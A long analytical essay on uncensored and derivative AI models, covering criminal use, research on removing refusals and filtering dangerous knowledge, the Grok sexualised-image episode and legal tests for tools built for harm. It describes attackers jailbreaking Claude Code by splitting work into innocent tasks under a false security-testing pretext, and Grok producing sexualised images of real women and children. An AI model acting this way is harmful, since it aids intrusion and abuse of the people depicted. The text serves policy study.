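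*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) studied how people on underground forums and chat channels had adopted generative AI, drawing on a collection of more than 100 million posts from over 15 years. It found a lot of interest but little disruption. People with few skills gained little from AI coding tools because ready-made attack scripts were easier to use. Most people who did adopt AI used mainstream products. The clearest effects were in areas that criminals had already automated heavily, such as social media bots, search-engine fraud and some romance scams.

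Hughes and colleagues also think that others have overstated the role of uncensored models as hacking instructors, because newcomers learn to hack largely by joining a community and value the friendships and status as much as the information. A chatbot that answers every question provides only the information. Their account is plausible for forum members, but it may not hold for someone who prefers to work alone.

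Their study covers the ordinary cybercrime underground and leaves out organised crime groups and states, which have more money and more reason to keep quiet. Attackers' use of AI may also be changing. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published in May 2026, describes a shift from early experiments to "industrial-scale application of generative models". But that report covers AI in general, so it does not show that uncensored models or criminal chatbots are responsible.

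The evidence on uncensored models specifically is mostly anecdotal. NPR describes a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research the explosives needed to destroy a building. It also describes a forum user who wanted help with scam calls and was recommended the automated tool. Neither account shows that an attack or fraud followed.

The studies in this section rely on repositories, listings and forum posts, which record what people offer and discuss. Police cases would be stronger evidence, because a seized computer could show what a suspect asked a model and what the suspect did next, but none of the studies draws on them. The lack of cases is not very reassuring. Nobody else sees what a person asks a downloaded model, so investigators would often have to seize the device to learn that the person had used one.

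Uncensored models may also cause a harm that forum studies would not detect. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a US government-supported counterterrorism centre, told NPR that some of these models respond to a bomb plot with cheerful encouragement, and he worries about the effect on an isolated person. If he is right to worry, removing a model's safety training would do harm even where the facts about explosives are easy to find elsewhere.

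### Lawful reasons to want an uncensored model

Safety training makes models refuse some legal requests, which tends to affect people who work with unpleasant material most often. Noam Schwartz, who runs an AI security company, told NPR that models without safeguards are useful for cybersecurity research and for catching bad actors. Hunter suggested that police could use one to simulate possible terrorist attacks. A defender testing a company's network may need the same working attack code as a criminal, and a model cannot reliably distinguish between them.

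Modifiers' descriptions of their models point to other uses. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, the most common stated function was general uncensored content, followed by sexual role-play. Descriptions of another 390 models mentioned medical advice or anatomy, and 807 mentioned unrestricted coding, both of which can trigger refusals. Only 413 of the 11,598 mentioned offensive cybersecurity, which includes lawful testing. Modifiers have reason to make their models sound respectable, but they advertise so much sexual and violent content that they seem to have made little effort to do so.

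Some users object to the refusals on principle. The developer of the automated tool told NPR that AI is a tool for retrieving information, much like a search engine, and that a handful of companies should not decide what is acceptable to ask. He also argued that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently. These arguments are stronger for political speech than for bomb-making. A model may refuse several of the requests in Sokhansanj's test, such as questioning the Chinese Communist Party's role in the Cultural Revolution, because of where its developer is based, and a user in another country has every right to make them.

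Sokhansanj suggests that developers could reduce the demand for uncensored models by letting people adjust a model's values to match their own. A novelist who could switch off only the refusals about violence in fiction would have less need for a model that also answers questions about explosives. Such adjustments would not help a security researcher who needs working attack code, and anyone who wanted a model with no limits could still make one.

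## How much of the harm comes from the derivative and how much from the general model

A ban on derivatives can prevent only the harm that people could not do with the general model alone. How much harm that is depends on how the derivative differs from the general model, and it may sometimes be very little.

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out a six-step method for estimating marginal risk. An analyst first describes the threat, including who would act and with what resources, then estimates how much of that harm already happens and how well existing defences handle it. Next, the analyst looks for evidence that the new technology increases the harm, assesses how easily defences could adapt, and states the assumptions behind the answer. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found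 six of the analyses incomplete.

Research on open-weight models has asked what they add beyond closed models and older technology such as web search. A derivative should be compared with a world in which everyone can still get the base model but nobody can get the derivative, because a perfectly enforced ban on the derivative would produce that world.

### What each kind of derivative adds

An adapter that reproduces a private individual's likeness adds an ability the base model lacks, because the base developer probably never had pictures of that person. Partly for this reason, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open-weight models pose a considerable marginal risk of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). People had long faked nudes with photo-editing software, and one bot using older techniques had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women by 2020. But an adapter can depict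 a specific person, and once someone has published it, people with no skill can use it. The adapter's share of the harm is shrinking as newer models make it unnecessary.

Removing refusals is harder to assess, because a dangerous answer requires both knowledge and compliance, and whoever removes the refusals supplies only the compliance. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measured the two separately in open-weight models from Meta and Alibaba with 0.5 billion to 405 billion weights. It tested knowledge with harmless multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that stand in for dangerous ones. It tested compliance with a set of 1,111 openly harmful requests. It then multiplied the share of questions answered correctly by the share of requests the model complied with.

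Removing refusals made no significant difference to the models' knowledge. Meta's largest model answered about 85 per cent of the biology questions correctly, and its smallest about 55 per cent. Compliance was typically below 5 per cent in the original models and reached up to 95 per cent in the altered ones. Multiplying accuracy by compliance gives a combined score that could rise from about 0.04 to about 0.8 for the largest model, but only to about 0.5 for the smallest. Dombrowski and colleagues call this increase the safety gap, and it grew with model size for both companies.

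No single percentage correctly describes the derivative's share of the harm, because the two factors, the general model's knowledge and the derivative's compliance, multiply. The modifier is responsible for nearly all of the increase in harm over the original model, while the base developer is responsible for all of the increase over an equally compliant model without knowledge of biology. A legislature could prevent the harm by controlling either factor, so the choice depends on which is easier to control and what else would be lost.

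The scores are rough. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the same biology questions. The smallest model's 55 per cent may therefore reflect very little knowledge, and the gap in knowledge between small and large models is probably bigger than the gap in their scores. Answering exam questions is also very different from making a weapon. Still, the trend matters for developers who test only the version with its refusals intact. That version's score stays low however large the model is, so the test would miss most of what someone could expose by modifying the model.

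Some of the chatbots sold to criminals were almost nothing more than general models in new packaging. Packaging adds no knowledge, though it can make a model more convenient to use. That convenience may matter little to a skilled hacker, but it matters a great deal for fake nudes, because far more people will upload a photograph and click than will install a model. A general product can offer the same convenience, as one did in early 2026 to anyone with an account on X.

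### Grok in early 2026

Elon Musk's company xAI owns X and makes Grok, a chatbot with a public account there. In late December 2025, users began asking Grok to alter photographs of real women and children by removing their clothes, putting them in bikinis or posing them sexually, and Grok posted the results publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok made 311,762 images in the nine days before his post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after.

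There are two main estimates of how many of the images were sexual. Conger and colleagues of the *New York Times* used one AI model to detect women in 525,000 of the images and another to classify whether each image was sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41 per cent of the posts, or 1.8 million, probably contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which researches online hate and disinformation, took a random sample of 20,000 images from an 11-day period. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, 12,995 of these were sexualised images of men, women or children, which scales up to about three million.

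The Center also found 101 sexualised images in its sample that appeared to show children, from which it estimated a total of about 23,000. Because the sample contained so few, sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000, before allowing for classification errors. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, describes all 23,000 as CSAM. The evidence doesn't establish that, because the Center's definition of "sexualised" included swimwear and some of the images may not meet a legal definition of CSAM.

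Neither total is a count of NCII. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, the Center did not examine the original photographs or the prompts, or establish whether anyone had consented. Some users presumably altered pictures of themselves. But even if one in ten of the 1.8 million images showed a real woman who had not consented, that would be 180,000 in nine days. By comparison, one of the largest deepfake forums held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, though those were pornographic and many of Grok's pictures were of women in bikinis.

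X's first change, on 8 January, limited image creation on the platform to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. The following week it said nobody could use Grok's X account to put real people in revealing clothing. It also promised to stop Grok from generating such images wherever they were illegal, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

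The new limits on the X account did not apply to Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual content in private. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that the Internet Watch Foundation found people had used the app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13. Removal was also slow. On 15 January, 29 per cent of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still accessible on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

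The problem continued after the January changes. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reports that an investigation found explicit material still on the Grok platform in June. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites Reuters findings that Grok still made sexualised images when users told it the people in them had not consented.

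Regulators reacted quickly but have been slow to reach decisions. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that the case was still open in mid-October and had been narrowed to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom could fine X up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

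Ofcom (2026) said in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, because the Online Safety Act broadly covers only services where users share content with one another, search services and publishers of pornography. A chatbot that makes a picture for one user in private may not fall into any of these categories.

The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to the platform. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports had mentioned Grok, and that one had classed the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item". The Commission had not reached a decision by early December.

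California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter on 16 January. Ten days later, the Michigan Attorney General's *Attorney General Nessel Demands Action from xAI* (2026) announced a joint demand with a bipartisan group of 35 attorneys general. Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026) reports a class action alleging that xAI knew of the danger to women and girls and chose to profit from it.

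None of this required a specialised derivative. A prosecutor could argue that xAI had packaged its model for abuse, but Grok answers questions on almost any subject, so a purpose test would probably not cover it. The European Union's ban on nudification tools, which took effect in early December 2026, avoids this gap by also covering general systems that lack safeguards.

The underlying model was only part of the cause, though. The number of images fell when X changed who could use the feature, and in the same month Grok's X account refused to make pictures that its app would still make. Other image tools had the same ability, but free access, public replies and Musk's own post helped cause abuse on this scale. That is a reason to regulate products offered to the public, whether or not anyone has specialised them.

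### Crime committed with ordinary language models

Criminals have also used general language models without altering them. Anthropic's threat intelligence report of August 2025 describes a criminal who used its coding product, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. In November 2025 the company reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used the same product to attack about 30 targets and had broken into a few of them. The attackers divided the work into innocent-looking tasks and told the model that it was helping a security firm with defensive testing. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work.

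The criminal chatbots that ran on jailbroken commercial models fit the same pattern. If attackers can get this much help from a model that still has its safety training, an uncensored copy of a weaker model may add little.

We can't tell from these reports what share of AI-assisted crime involves unmodified models, because each company sees only what happens on its own service. Anthropic could detect the attackers and close their accounts, which is an advantage of keeping a model on the developer's servers. But Kapoor and colleagues caution that a provider may be unable to tell an attacker from a defender.

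### Taking the knowledge out of the base model

A base developer could instead try to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the model, so that a modifier cannot expose it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (short pieces of text). For some models, they first removed biology documents that could help someone make a weapon. A keyword search flagged suspect documents, and in one version a small AI classifier then restored the harmless ones to the data for the final stage of training. The stricter filter removed 8 to 9 per cent of documents. Running the classifier took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

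The filtered models performed about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On biology questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, the filtered models did no better than chance when they could not compare the possible answers. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps. The filtered models substantially resisted this, whereas several hundred steps or fewer had been enough to undo earlier safeguards. Further training on ordinary encyclopaedia text quickly undid the other safeguards in the study but did not restore the filtered knowledge.

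This is good evidence that a base developer can add a safeguard that a modifier cannot easily reverse. It is less clear how long the safeguard would withstand a determined attacker. The fine-tuning took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to do that could probably continue for longer. They think obtaining good training material would be harder, since the harmless stand-in dataset and its test questions had cost more than $200,000 to make.

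The filtered models could also use dangerous information if someone supplied it with the question, for example through a search tool. An additional safeguard blocked this, but all the defences failed against an attack that combined supplied information with fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person with such a search tool could read the results without the model, which limits how much the model adds. But a capable model might still help a novice understand and apply them. The experiment could not measure this because it used small models and multiple-choice questions.

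Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. Other researchers have filtered out toxic text and found the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small number of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or readiness to comply. Filtering cannot stop someone from modifying a model to add a particular woman's face, because that person supplies the pictures of her.

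Hacking is a particularly difficult case because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, the coding ability that makes a model commercially valuable can also help an attacker. A developer could remove documents about a few pathogens from a model's training data without most customers noticing, but could hardly sell a coding assistant unable to find flaws in software.

### Giving the full ability only to vetted users

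A developer that cannot remove an ability without damaging the model can instead limit who has access to that ability. In November 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. This gives security researchers who need working attack code a lawful alternative to an uncensored model.

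Restricting access to a general model works only while its weights stay on the company's servers and nobody publishes an equally capable model. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity. If that gap holds, people will be able to download and uncensor a model with similar hacking skills about half a year after the restricted one appears. Defenders with early access could use that time to find and repair flaws, but they would have to do so again with each new generation of models.

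### Whether to start with the derivative or the base model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case against relying on controls over the model itself in a 2024 essay, *AI safety is not a model property*. They argue that whether an output is dangerous depends on context the model doesn't have. For example, a request for a persuasive email may be the same whether the sender is advertising a product or trying to steal a password. They think making the model refuse more often would block honest users without reliably stopping dishonest ones, so defences should concentrate where attacks happen, such as in email systems.

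The paper that both men wrote with Bommasani and others applies similar reasoning to fake nudes. Because many image models run on a phone or a laptop, the paper concludes that preventing the spread of general models is usually not feasible, whereas a crackdown on models tailored to NCII is "feasible and warranted". Restricting general models would also sacrifice benefits of open weights, which let a hospital use AI without sending patients' records to another company and let scientists repeat an experiment after a commercial provider has retired its model.

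People who want control to begin with the base model argue that nobody can undo an open release, which Kapoor and colleagues accept, so prosecuting modifiers after a serious danger emerges may come too late. For a biological weapon, the first evidence of harm could be an attack. The modifier may also be the attacker, working alone and never publishing anything that police could find. The Safety Gap Toolkit results strengthen this argument, because the ability that such a person could expose grows with model size.

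Those who agree with Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that irreversibility justifies caution only if the release adds substantial risk, which someone still has to show. A national restriction may also achieve little if modifiers switch to foreign base models. And Grok's developer kept the model's weights private and had full control over it, but still allowed the abuse, so keeping weights private does not guarantee that a company will act responsibly.

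Grok also supports the opposite argument. X reduced the flood of images within days of deciding to act, because it still controlled access to the model. *Deep Ignorance* partly answers the claim that safety is not a property of a model. An email may be fraudulent only because of its context, but knowledge of how to modify a virus is a property of the model itself, and in that experiment the knowledge was still missing after a good deal of tampering.

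The two sides are often talking about different harms. For NCII, Kapoor and colleagues are right that tailored models are a sensible target, although Grok shows that the law also needs to cover general services. For detailed knowledge of biological weapons, the base model is the better target, because uncensored models have too many lawful uses for a purpose test to work well and a single successful attack could be catastrophic.

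The disagreement is hardest to settle for hacking. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws as low, partly because they knew of no evidence that attackers had successfully used open-weight models this way. They expected such assessments to change as models improved. Anthropic's 2025 cases and its decision to vet users are good reasons to revisit that rating, though they concern closed models and don't show what attackers have done with open ones.

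## How the law decides that a tool is built for harm

A legislature that restricts derivatives must define which ones it means. Lawmakers have defined harmful tools many times, including in a 1929 treaty on counterfeiting money and in later laws on hidden microphones, hacking programs and drug pipes. These definitions differ in how closely a tool must be tied to harm and in what the prosecution must prove about the supplier.

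### "Exclusively" or "primarily"

The Convention on Cybercrime, a treaty signed in Budapest in 2001, was partly meant to stop a black market in hacking tools. Article 6 requires member countries to outlaw making, selling, importing or distributing certain devices, including computer programs. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2001) records that the drafters debated at length whether to cover only devices designed "exclusively or specifically" for committing offences. Under that rule, a seller could escape conviction by naming one innocent use. The drafters rejected it because prosecutors would hardly ever be able to prove that a device had been designed only for crime.

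The drafters also rejected the opposite approach of covering every device, including lawful ones, and letting guilt depend entirely on the person's intent. They compromised on devices "designed or adapted primarily" for committing one of the treaty's computer offences. Because the wording includes "adapted", a fine-tuned model could qualify even if the developer of its base model had no criminal aim.

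The Council of Europe expected the word "primarily" alone to exclude most dual-use devices. Even then, the treaty covers suppliers only if they specifically intend that someone will use the device to commit an offence, and it exempts tools created for authorised security testing. "Making available" a device includes putting it online, and the drafters also meant the term to cover compiling links to such devices.

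The treaty doesn't explain how to decide what a program is primarily for. One could count its uses, or ask what it does best or what its maker intended. Germany implemented the treaty through section 202c of its criminal code, which came into force in August 2007. The section punishes anyone who prepares a data crime by making, obtaining or distributing computer programs "whose purpose" is to commit one. Germany's highest court then had to choose how to determine a program's purpose.

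The German government had said that a program could qualify even if crime was only one of its purposes, which alarmed professional security testers. Within weeks, a trade magazine filed a criminal complaint against the government's information-security agency for promoting a password cracker, according to *Hacker-Paragraph* (2007), a briefing by the law firm Feil Rechtsanwälte.

Three people challenged section 202c before Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. One had run a company that broke into clients' networks at their request, partly with malware collected from anonymous hacker forums. Another was a Berlin lecturer who gave students network-scanning software and had heard that a few of them misused it. In *BVerfG 2 BvR 2233/07* (2009), the court rejected all three challenges because the law, properly interpreted, did not cover what they were doing.

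The court reasoned that a program's purpose depends on a person's intention, so a program qualifies only if someone developed or modified it with the intention of committing these crimes. That intention must also show outwardly, for example in the program itself or in advertising clearly aimed at illegal uses. The lecturer's scanner did not qualify because it was merely suitable for crime. Some of the company's malware could qualify, but the company lacked criminal intent because its clients had agreed to the tests.

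However, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court warned that someone with a lawful aim could still commit the offence by passing such malware to people they had no reason to trust. The person need only expect and accept that others will misuse the program, which a court could readily infer if they had posted it online for anyone to download. This warning would apply to someone who openly published a model trained to break into computers, but probably not to someone who published an uncensored chatbot, because section 202c does not cover dual-use programs.

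The German approach protects security researchers well, but it also protects a maker who keeps criminal aims private and builds a tool that looks ordinary.

### What the supplier knows or intends

Section 3A of Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers "any article", including any program or data, without defining a hacking tool. The offence depends on the state of mind of the person who handles the article. Anyone who "makes, adapts, supplies or offers to supply" an article commits an offence if they intend it to be used for hacking. For a supplier, believing that it is "likely to be used" that way is enough. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

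This is close to the option that the Budapest drafters rejected. Unlike the German law, it can cover a person who sells an ordinary network scanner to a known criminal. But it requires evidence of what the supplier was thinking, and the word "likely" could worry honest suppliers of security tools.

According to the official notes to the *Police and Justice Act 2006*, which added section 3A, when someone is charged with the second offence for supplying multiple articles, the prosecution must prove its case about at least one particular article. It cannot rely on the supplier's belief that some proportion of them would be misused. A shop that sells 1,000 copies of a program and expects 50 buyers to be criminals would therefore be safe from conviction unless it had reason to suspect a particular buyer.

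It is unclear how this applies to a model that anyone can download. If each download counts as a separate article, the person who posted the model knows nothing about any recipient. If the posted file counts as a single article, that person may well believe somebody will use it for a crime. The notes date from 2006 and don't settle the point.

In American law, whether an item counts as drug equipment depends on its customers as a group. In the Supreme Court case *Posters `N' Things, Ltd. v. United States* (1994), the owner of an Iowa shop had sold pipes, scales and powders for diluting drugs, and had advertised "Coke Kits". The law banned mail-order sales of items "primarily intended or designed for use" with illegal drugs. The owner argued that "primarily intended" referred to the seller's own intent.

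The court disagreed, holding that some items are "designed for use" with drugs because their features make any other use contrived, such as using a water pipe as a flower vase. "Primarily intended" refers to what customers in general are likely to do with an item. The law listed eight factors for deciding this, including the instructions supplied and how the shop displayed the item. A razor blade displayed among cocaine kits might count as drug equipment, though a razor blade on its own does not.

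The prosecution also had to prove that the seller knew customers were likely to use the goods with drugs, but not that the seller wanted them to. The U.S. Supreme Court observed that a seller's purpose is to sell, and that if prosecutors had to prove more, sellers could escape conviction by showing they did not care what happened next. Misunderstanding the law does not help a seller either. In a later case, published on Justia, an appeal court upheld a decision to exclude a shopkeeper's evidence that distributors and similar businesses had told him his goods were legal.

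This knowledge rule suits commercial sellers of AI tools better than a requirement of intent, because many of them are also indifferent to their customers' aims. But the rule depends on someone knowing how customers generally use the product. Police can ask drug users and search shops, but they can't observe how people use a downloaded model.

### "Primarily useful" and the three copyright tests

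Since 1968, U.S. federal law (18 U.S.C. § 2512) has banned making, selling or possessing devices whose design makes them "primarily useful" for secretly intercepting communications. The ban applies to anyone "knowing or having reason to know" what the design is for, regardless of the maker's actual motive.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Scope of 18 U.S.C § 2512 Prohibitions* gives examples from the law's history. Congress meant the law to cover a transmitter hidden in a martini olive and microphones disguised as cuff links or staplers, but not the directional microphones that broadcasters use at sports events, even though a spy could point one at a private conversation. Disguise separates the two groups, since a broadcaster has no reason to hide a microphone in a stapler. A model has no outward shape, and the nearest equivalents are its training data and the settings its maker chose.

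The U.S. Department of Justice says that a "device" includes a set of parts from which someone could readily assemble one. American law treats certain parts for converting a rifle into a machine gun similarly. A similar rule for AI would help cover adapters, but if carelessly drafted, it could also count the base model as a part.

Section 2512 separately makes it a crime to advertise any device for use in secret interception, even one that is not primarily useful for it. A shop could lawfully sell an ordinary voice recorder but commit a crime by advertising it as a way to bug a spouse's car.

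Section 1201 of the American copyright act, reproduced in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, restricts tools for getting around copy protection. It bans a product if someone "primarily designed or produced" it for that purpose, if it has "only limited commercially significant purpose or use" apart from that purpose, or if the seller markets it for that purpose.

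A seller who avoids incriminating advertisements could still fail the first or second test, and one who designed a general product could fail the third. The section also applies to a "component, or part", so its wording would not exclude adapters. But a test of commercial significance is a poor fit for free models. Many derivatives have no commercial use, and a hobbyist's harmless project should not become unlawful for lacking one.

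### How marketing became evidence of purpose

American courts developed much of the law on advertising in copyright cases about people who supply the means for others to infringe. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) traces this law to a 1911 case about a silent film of *Ben-Hur*. The producer had not exhibited the film and argued that it had only sold reels to distributors. The Supreme Court held it liable because it "not only expected but invoked by advertisement" the infringing performances.

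In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), two film studios sued the maker of the Betamax video recorder because owners used it to copy television programmes. The court ruled for Sony by five votes to four, holding that copying equipment may lawfully be sold if it is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses", and that recording a programme to watch later was such a use. This capability test favours the maker because it protects a product for the lawful things it can do.

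Twenty-one years later, the makers of two file-sharing programs relied on that rule. People used the programs mainly to copy music and films illegally, but the programs could also be used to share files lawfully. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the court held that the *Sony* rule only stops judges from inferring a bad purpose from the product alone. If there is other evidence of that purpose, a lawful use does not excuse the distributor. Anyone who distributes a product "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for users' resulting infringement.

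The court relied on three kinds of evidence. Both companies had tried to attract former users of Napster, a file-sharing service that had closed after losing in court. Neither had tried to build a filter. Both sold advertising, so heavier use brought in more revenue. Ochoa notes that the court said the lack of a filter would not have been enough by itself. An AI company could make the same argument about weak safeguards.

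*Cox v. Sony*, decided on 25 March 2026, made it harder to hold suppliers liable for infringement just because they know about it. Record companies had sent Cox, an internet provider, more than 163,000 notices of suspected infringement by its subscribers in about two years. Cox had cut off 32 subscribers for infringement, compared with hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury had awarded the record companies $1 billion.

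The Supreme Court unanimously ruled for Cox. Seven justices held that a provider must have intended its service to be used for infringement, and that knowledge of infringement is not enough. A copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or sold a service "tailored" to infringement, meaning one with no substantial lawful use. The other two justices would have left open liability for aiding and abetting, but found too little evidence that Cox had meant to help infringement.

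Ochoa criticises the majority for ignoring the difference between a product and a service. Sony lost contact with a video recorder once a shop had sold it, whereas an internet provider deals with its customers every month and can stop serving one who keeps breaking the law. But *Sony Loss Strengthens Sony Standard in Cox ISP Copyright Decision*, from the American think tank AEI, welcomes the ruling because it gives online services the same protection as physical products. Ochoa's criticism seems right for AI services, because a company that runs a model on its own servers may know which customer keeps asking for fake nudes of a colleague.

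Banner Witcoff's *The Supreme Court Clarifies Intent Is the Touchstone for Contributory Copyright Liability* (2026), a law firm alert, predicts that AI developers will cite *Cox* and describe their models as general-purpose technology. The reasoning in *Cox* would separate the extremes quite well if courts applied it to NCII. A nudification service that advertises undressing "any woman" would be liable for encouraging abuse, and the developer of a general model would usually not be. But a host that knowingly distributed abusive models could also avoid liability if it did not promote them.

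*Cox* interprets judge-made copyright rules, so it does not prevent a legislature from writing a stricter law for AI tools. Even within copyright, lawyers disagree about how broadly it applies. In a pending appeal over section 1201, a company accused of getting around copy protection says the *Cox* test for tailored services is relevant. The recording industry's trade association replies that *Cox* is irrelevant to a ban enacted by Congress.

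### Four invented cases

To compare these formulas, imagine that a legislature copied each of them into a new law on fraud and NCII, and that prosecutors then considered four hypothetical suppliers.

In the first case, a man trains an adapter on 25 photographs of a former classmate, who is not famous. He posts it under her name with two respectable sample portraits and no sexual words. In the second, a hobbyist removes the refusals from a general chatbot and posts it with the description "answers everything". In the third, a company sells a wrapper that writes fake phishing emails, which employers send to their own staff as training. In the fourth, a company sells a general image editor. Its filters are so weak that users can undress the person in a photograph by phrasing the request indirectly. The company advertises only ordinary retouching.

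| Formula | Adapter of a private person | Uncensored chatbot | Phishing simulator | Image editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed "exclusively" for harm | No | No | No | No |
| "Designed or adapted primarily" for harm | Only with evidence of the maker's aim | No | No | No |
| "Primarily useful" for harm | Arguably | No | Depends on the design | No |
| Seller knows customers in general are likely to misuse it | Arguably | Probably not | No | No |
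| Supplier believes misuse "likely" | Depends on the recipient | Unclear | Depends on the customer | Depends on the customer |
| Marketed for harm | No | No | No | No |

The tests differ most on the adapter. Under the German reading of purpose, the man might escape conviction because of the respectable portraits, since nothing in the file or its description shows an abusive aim. Under the British formula, a court could convict him over a private message telling a friend what he wanted the adapter for. The "primarily useful" test may work best, since a court could reasonably ask what lawful use strangers would have for a model of a woman they have never heard of. But the lack of a lawful use wouldn't prove a *sexual* purpose, because someone could also use her likeness for fraud or a cruel joke. The consent rule discussed earlier would avoid this problem.

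None of the formulas clearly covers the chatbot. Its maker adapted it to answer everything, including harmful requests, but that does not make harm its primary purpose. The evidence on what people build with uncensored models also doesn't show that most users are criminals. A prosecutor could try the British offence of supplying an article in the belief that misuse is likely, but what counts as an article is unsettled.

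A phishing simulator writes the same emails a criminal would, and only the employer's permission makes them lawful. A court applying the "primarily useful" test would therefore have to look at the rest of the product's design. If the product sends emails only to addresses at a company that the customer has proved it controls, a thief would find it nearly useless. If it lets anyone copy the text and send it anywhere, it is about as useful for theft as for training. The vendor can protect itself by including the check, which is a good result for a law to produce. It would still commit the British offence if a customer asked for emails to a bank's account holders and it supplied them.

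The image editor falls outside almost every formula, although it may cause more harm than the other three suppliers together. It has many lawful uses and blameless advertising, and *Grokster* suggests that weak filters alone would not prove a bad purpose. Its supplier might be liable only if it had knowledge about a particular customer. A stricter purpose test would not help much, since the company has a lawful purpose. To cover the editor, a legislature needs to impose a separate duty to maintain safeguards, as the European Union has now done in its ban on nudification tools.

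### Why automated screening goes wrong

Courts can examine four suppliers one at a time, but a site that hosts hundreds of thousands of models has to rely on software to find the ones that seem built for harm. How often that software is wrong depends on both how good it is and how rare harmful models are.

A hypothetical test might catch 80 per cent of harmful items and wrongly flag 10 per cent of the rest. If a host applied it to the 1,643 applications built on uncensored models that 10a Labs found, and the harmful ones were exactly the 411 that 10a Labs classed as malicious, the test would correctly flag about 329 and miss about 82. It would also wrongly flag about 123 of the other 1,232, so about 27 per cent of its roughly 452 flags would be wrong.

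Suppose a host applies the same test to a general collection of 100,000 models, of which 1,000 are harmful. The test flags 800 of the harmful models and 10 per cent of the 99,000 harmless ones, which is 9,900. About 93 per cent of the 10,700 flags are therefore wrong.

The test is equally accurate in both calculations, but a quarter of the items are harmful in the first collection and only one in a hundred in the second. For at least half of the flags in the second collection to be right, the test could wrongly flag no more than about 0.8 per cent of harmless models. A vendor's report that a detector "catches 80 per cent" is therefore not enough for a host, which also needs to know how often the detector flags harmless models and what share of its collection is harmful.

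A host should not automatically delete every model such a test flags in a large collection, because doing so would remove about twelve harmless models for every harmful one. It can instead use the flags to decide which models people should review first. If each flag took ten minutes to review, all 10,700 would take nearly 1,800 hours, or roughly a year for one person. A large company could pay someone to do that, but a volunteer project probably could not.

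Narrowing the search first would make the flags considerably more accurate. Suppose the host could pick out 5,000 uploads that contain 800 of the 1,000 harmful models, perhaps by looking at accounts it had already sanctioned. The same test would then produce 640 correct flags and 420 wrong ones, so about 40 per cent would be wrong. But the host would miss 360 harmful models, compared with 200 before. That may be acceptable for uncensored chatbots, but it is much harder to accept for CSAM generators, because missing one is far worse than making someone review a harmless model.

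### Relabelling

Screening software mostly checks what uploaders write, so a seller can get round it by relabelling a harmful model. If relabelling halved the hypothetical test's success rate to 40 per cent, the test would flag only 400 of the 1,000 harmful models. It would still flag 9,900 harmless ones, so 96 per cent of its flags would be wrong.

Sellers of drug pipes tried relabelling their products long before AI. Sullum's *Tainted by drugs* describes shops with signs reading "For Tobacco Use Only", which do little good if a prosecutor doesn't believe them. The American test depends on an item's likely use, not on what the seller calls it.

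Other kinds of relabelling are harder to deal with. A seller can add a minor lawful feature, such as changing the colour of a dress, and call the abusive function an accident. It can also keep explicit promises off its own website and leave them to affiliates. Section 1201 partly addresses this, because it also covers marketing by someone who acts together with the seller and with the seller's knowledge. A modifier can also publish an adapter under a meaningless name on one site and explain what the adapter does on another.

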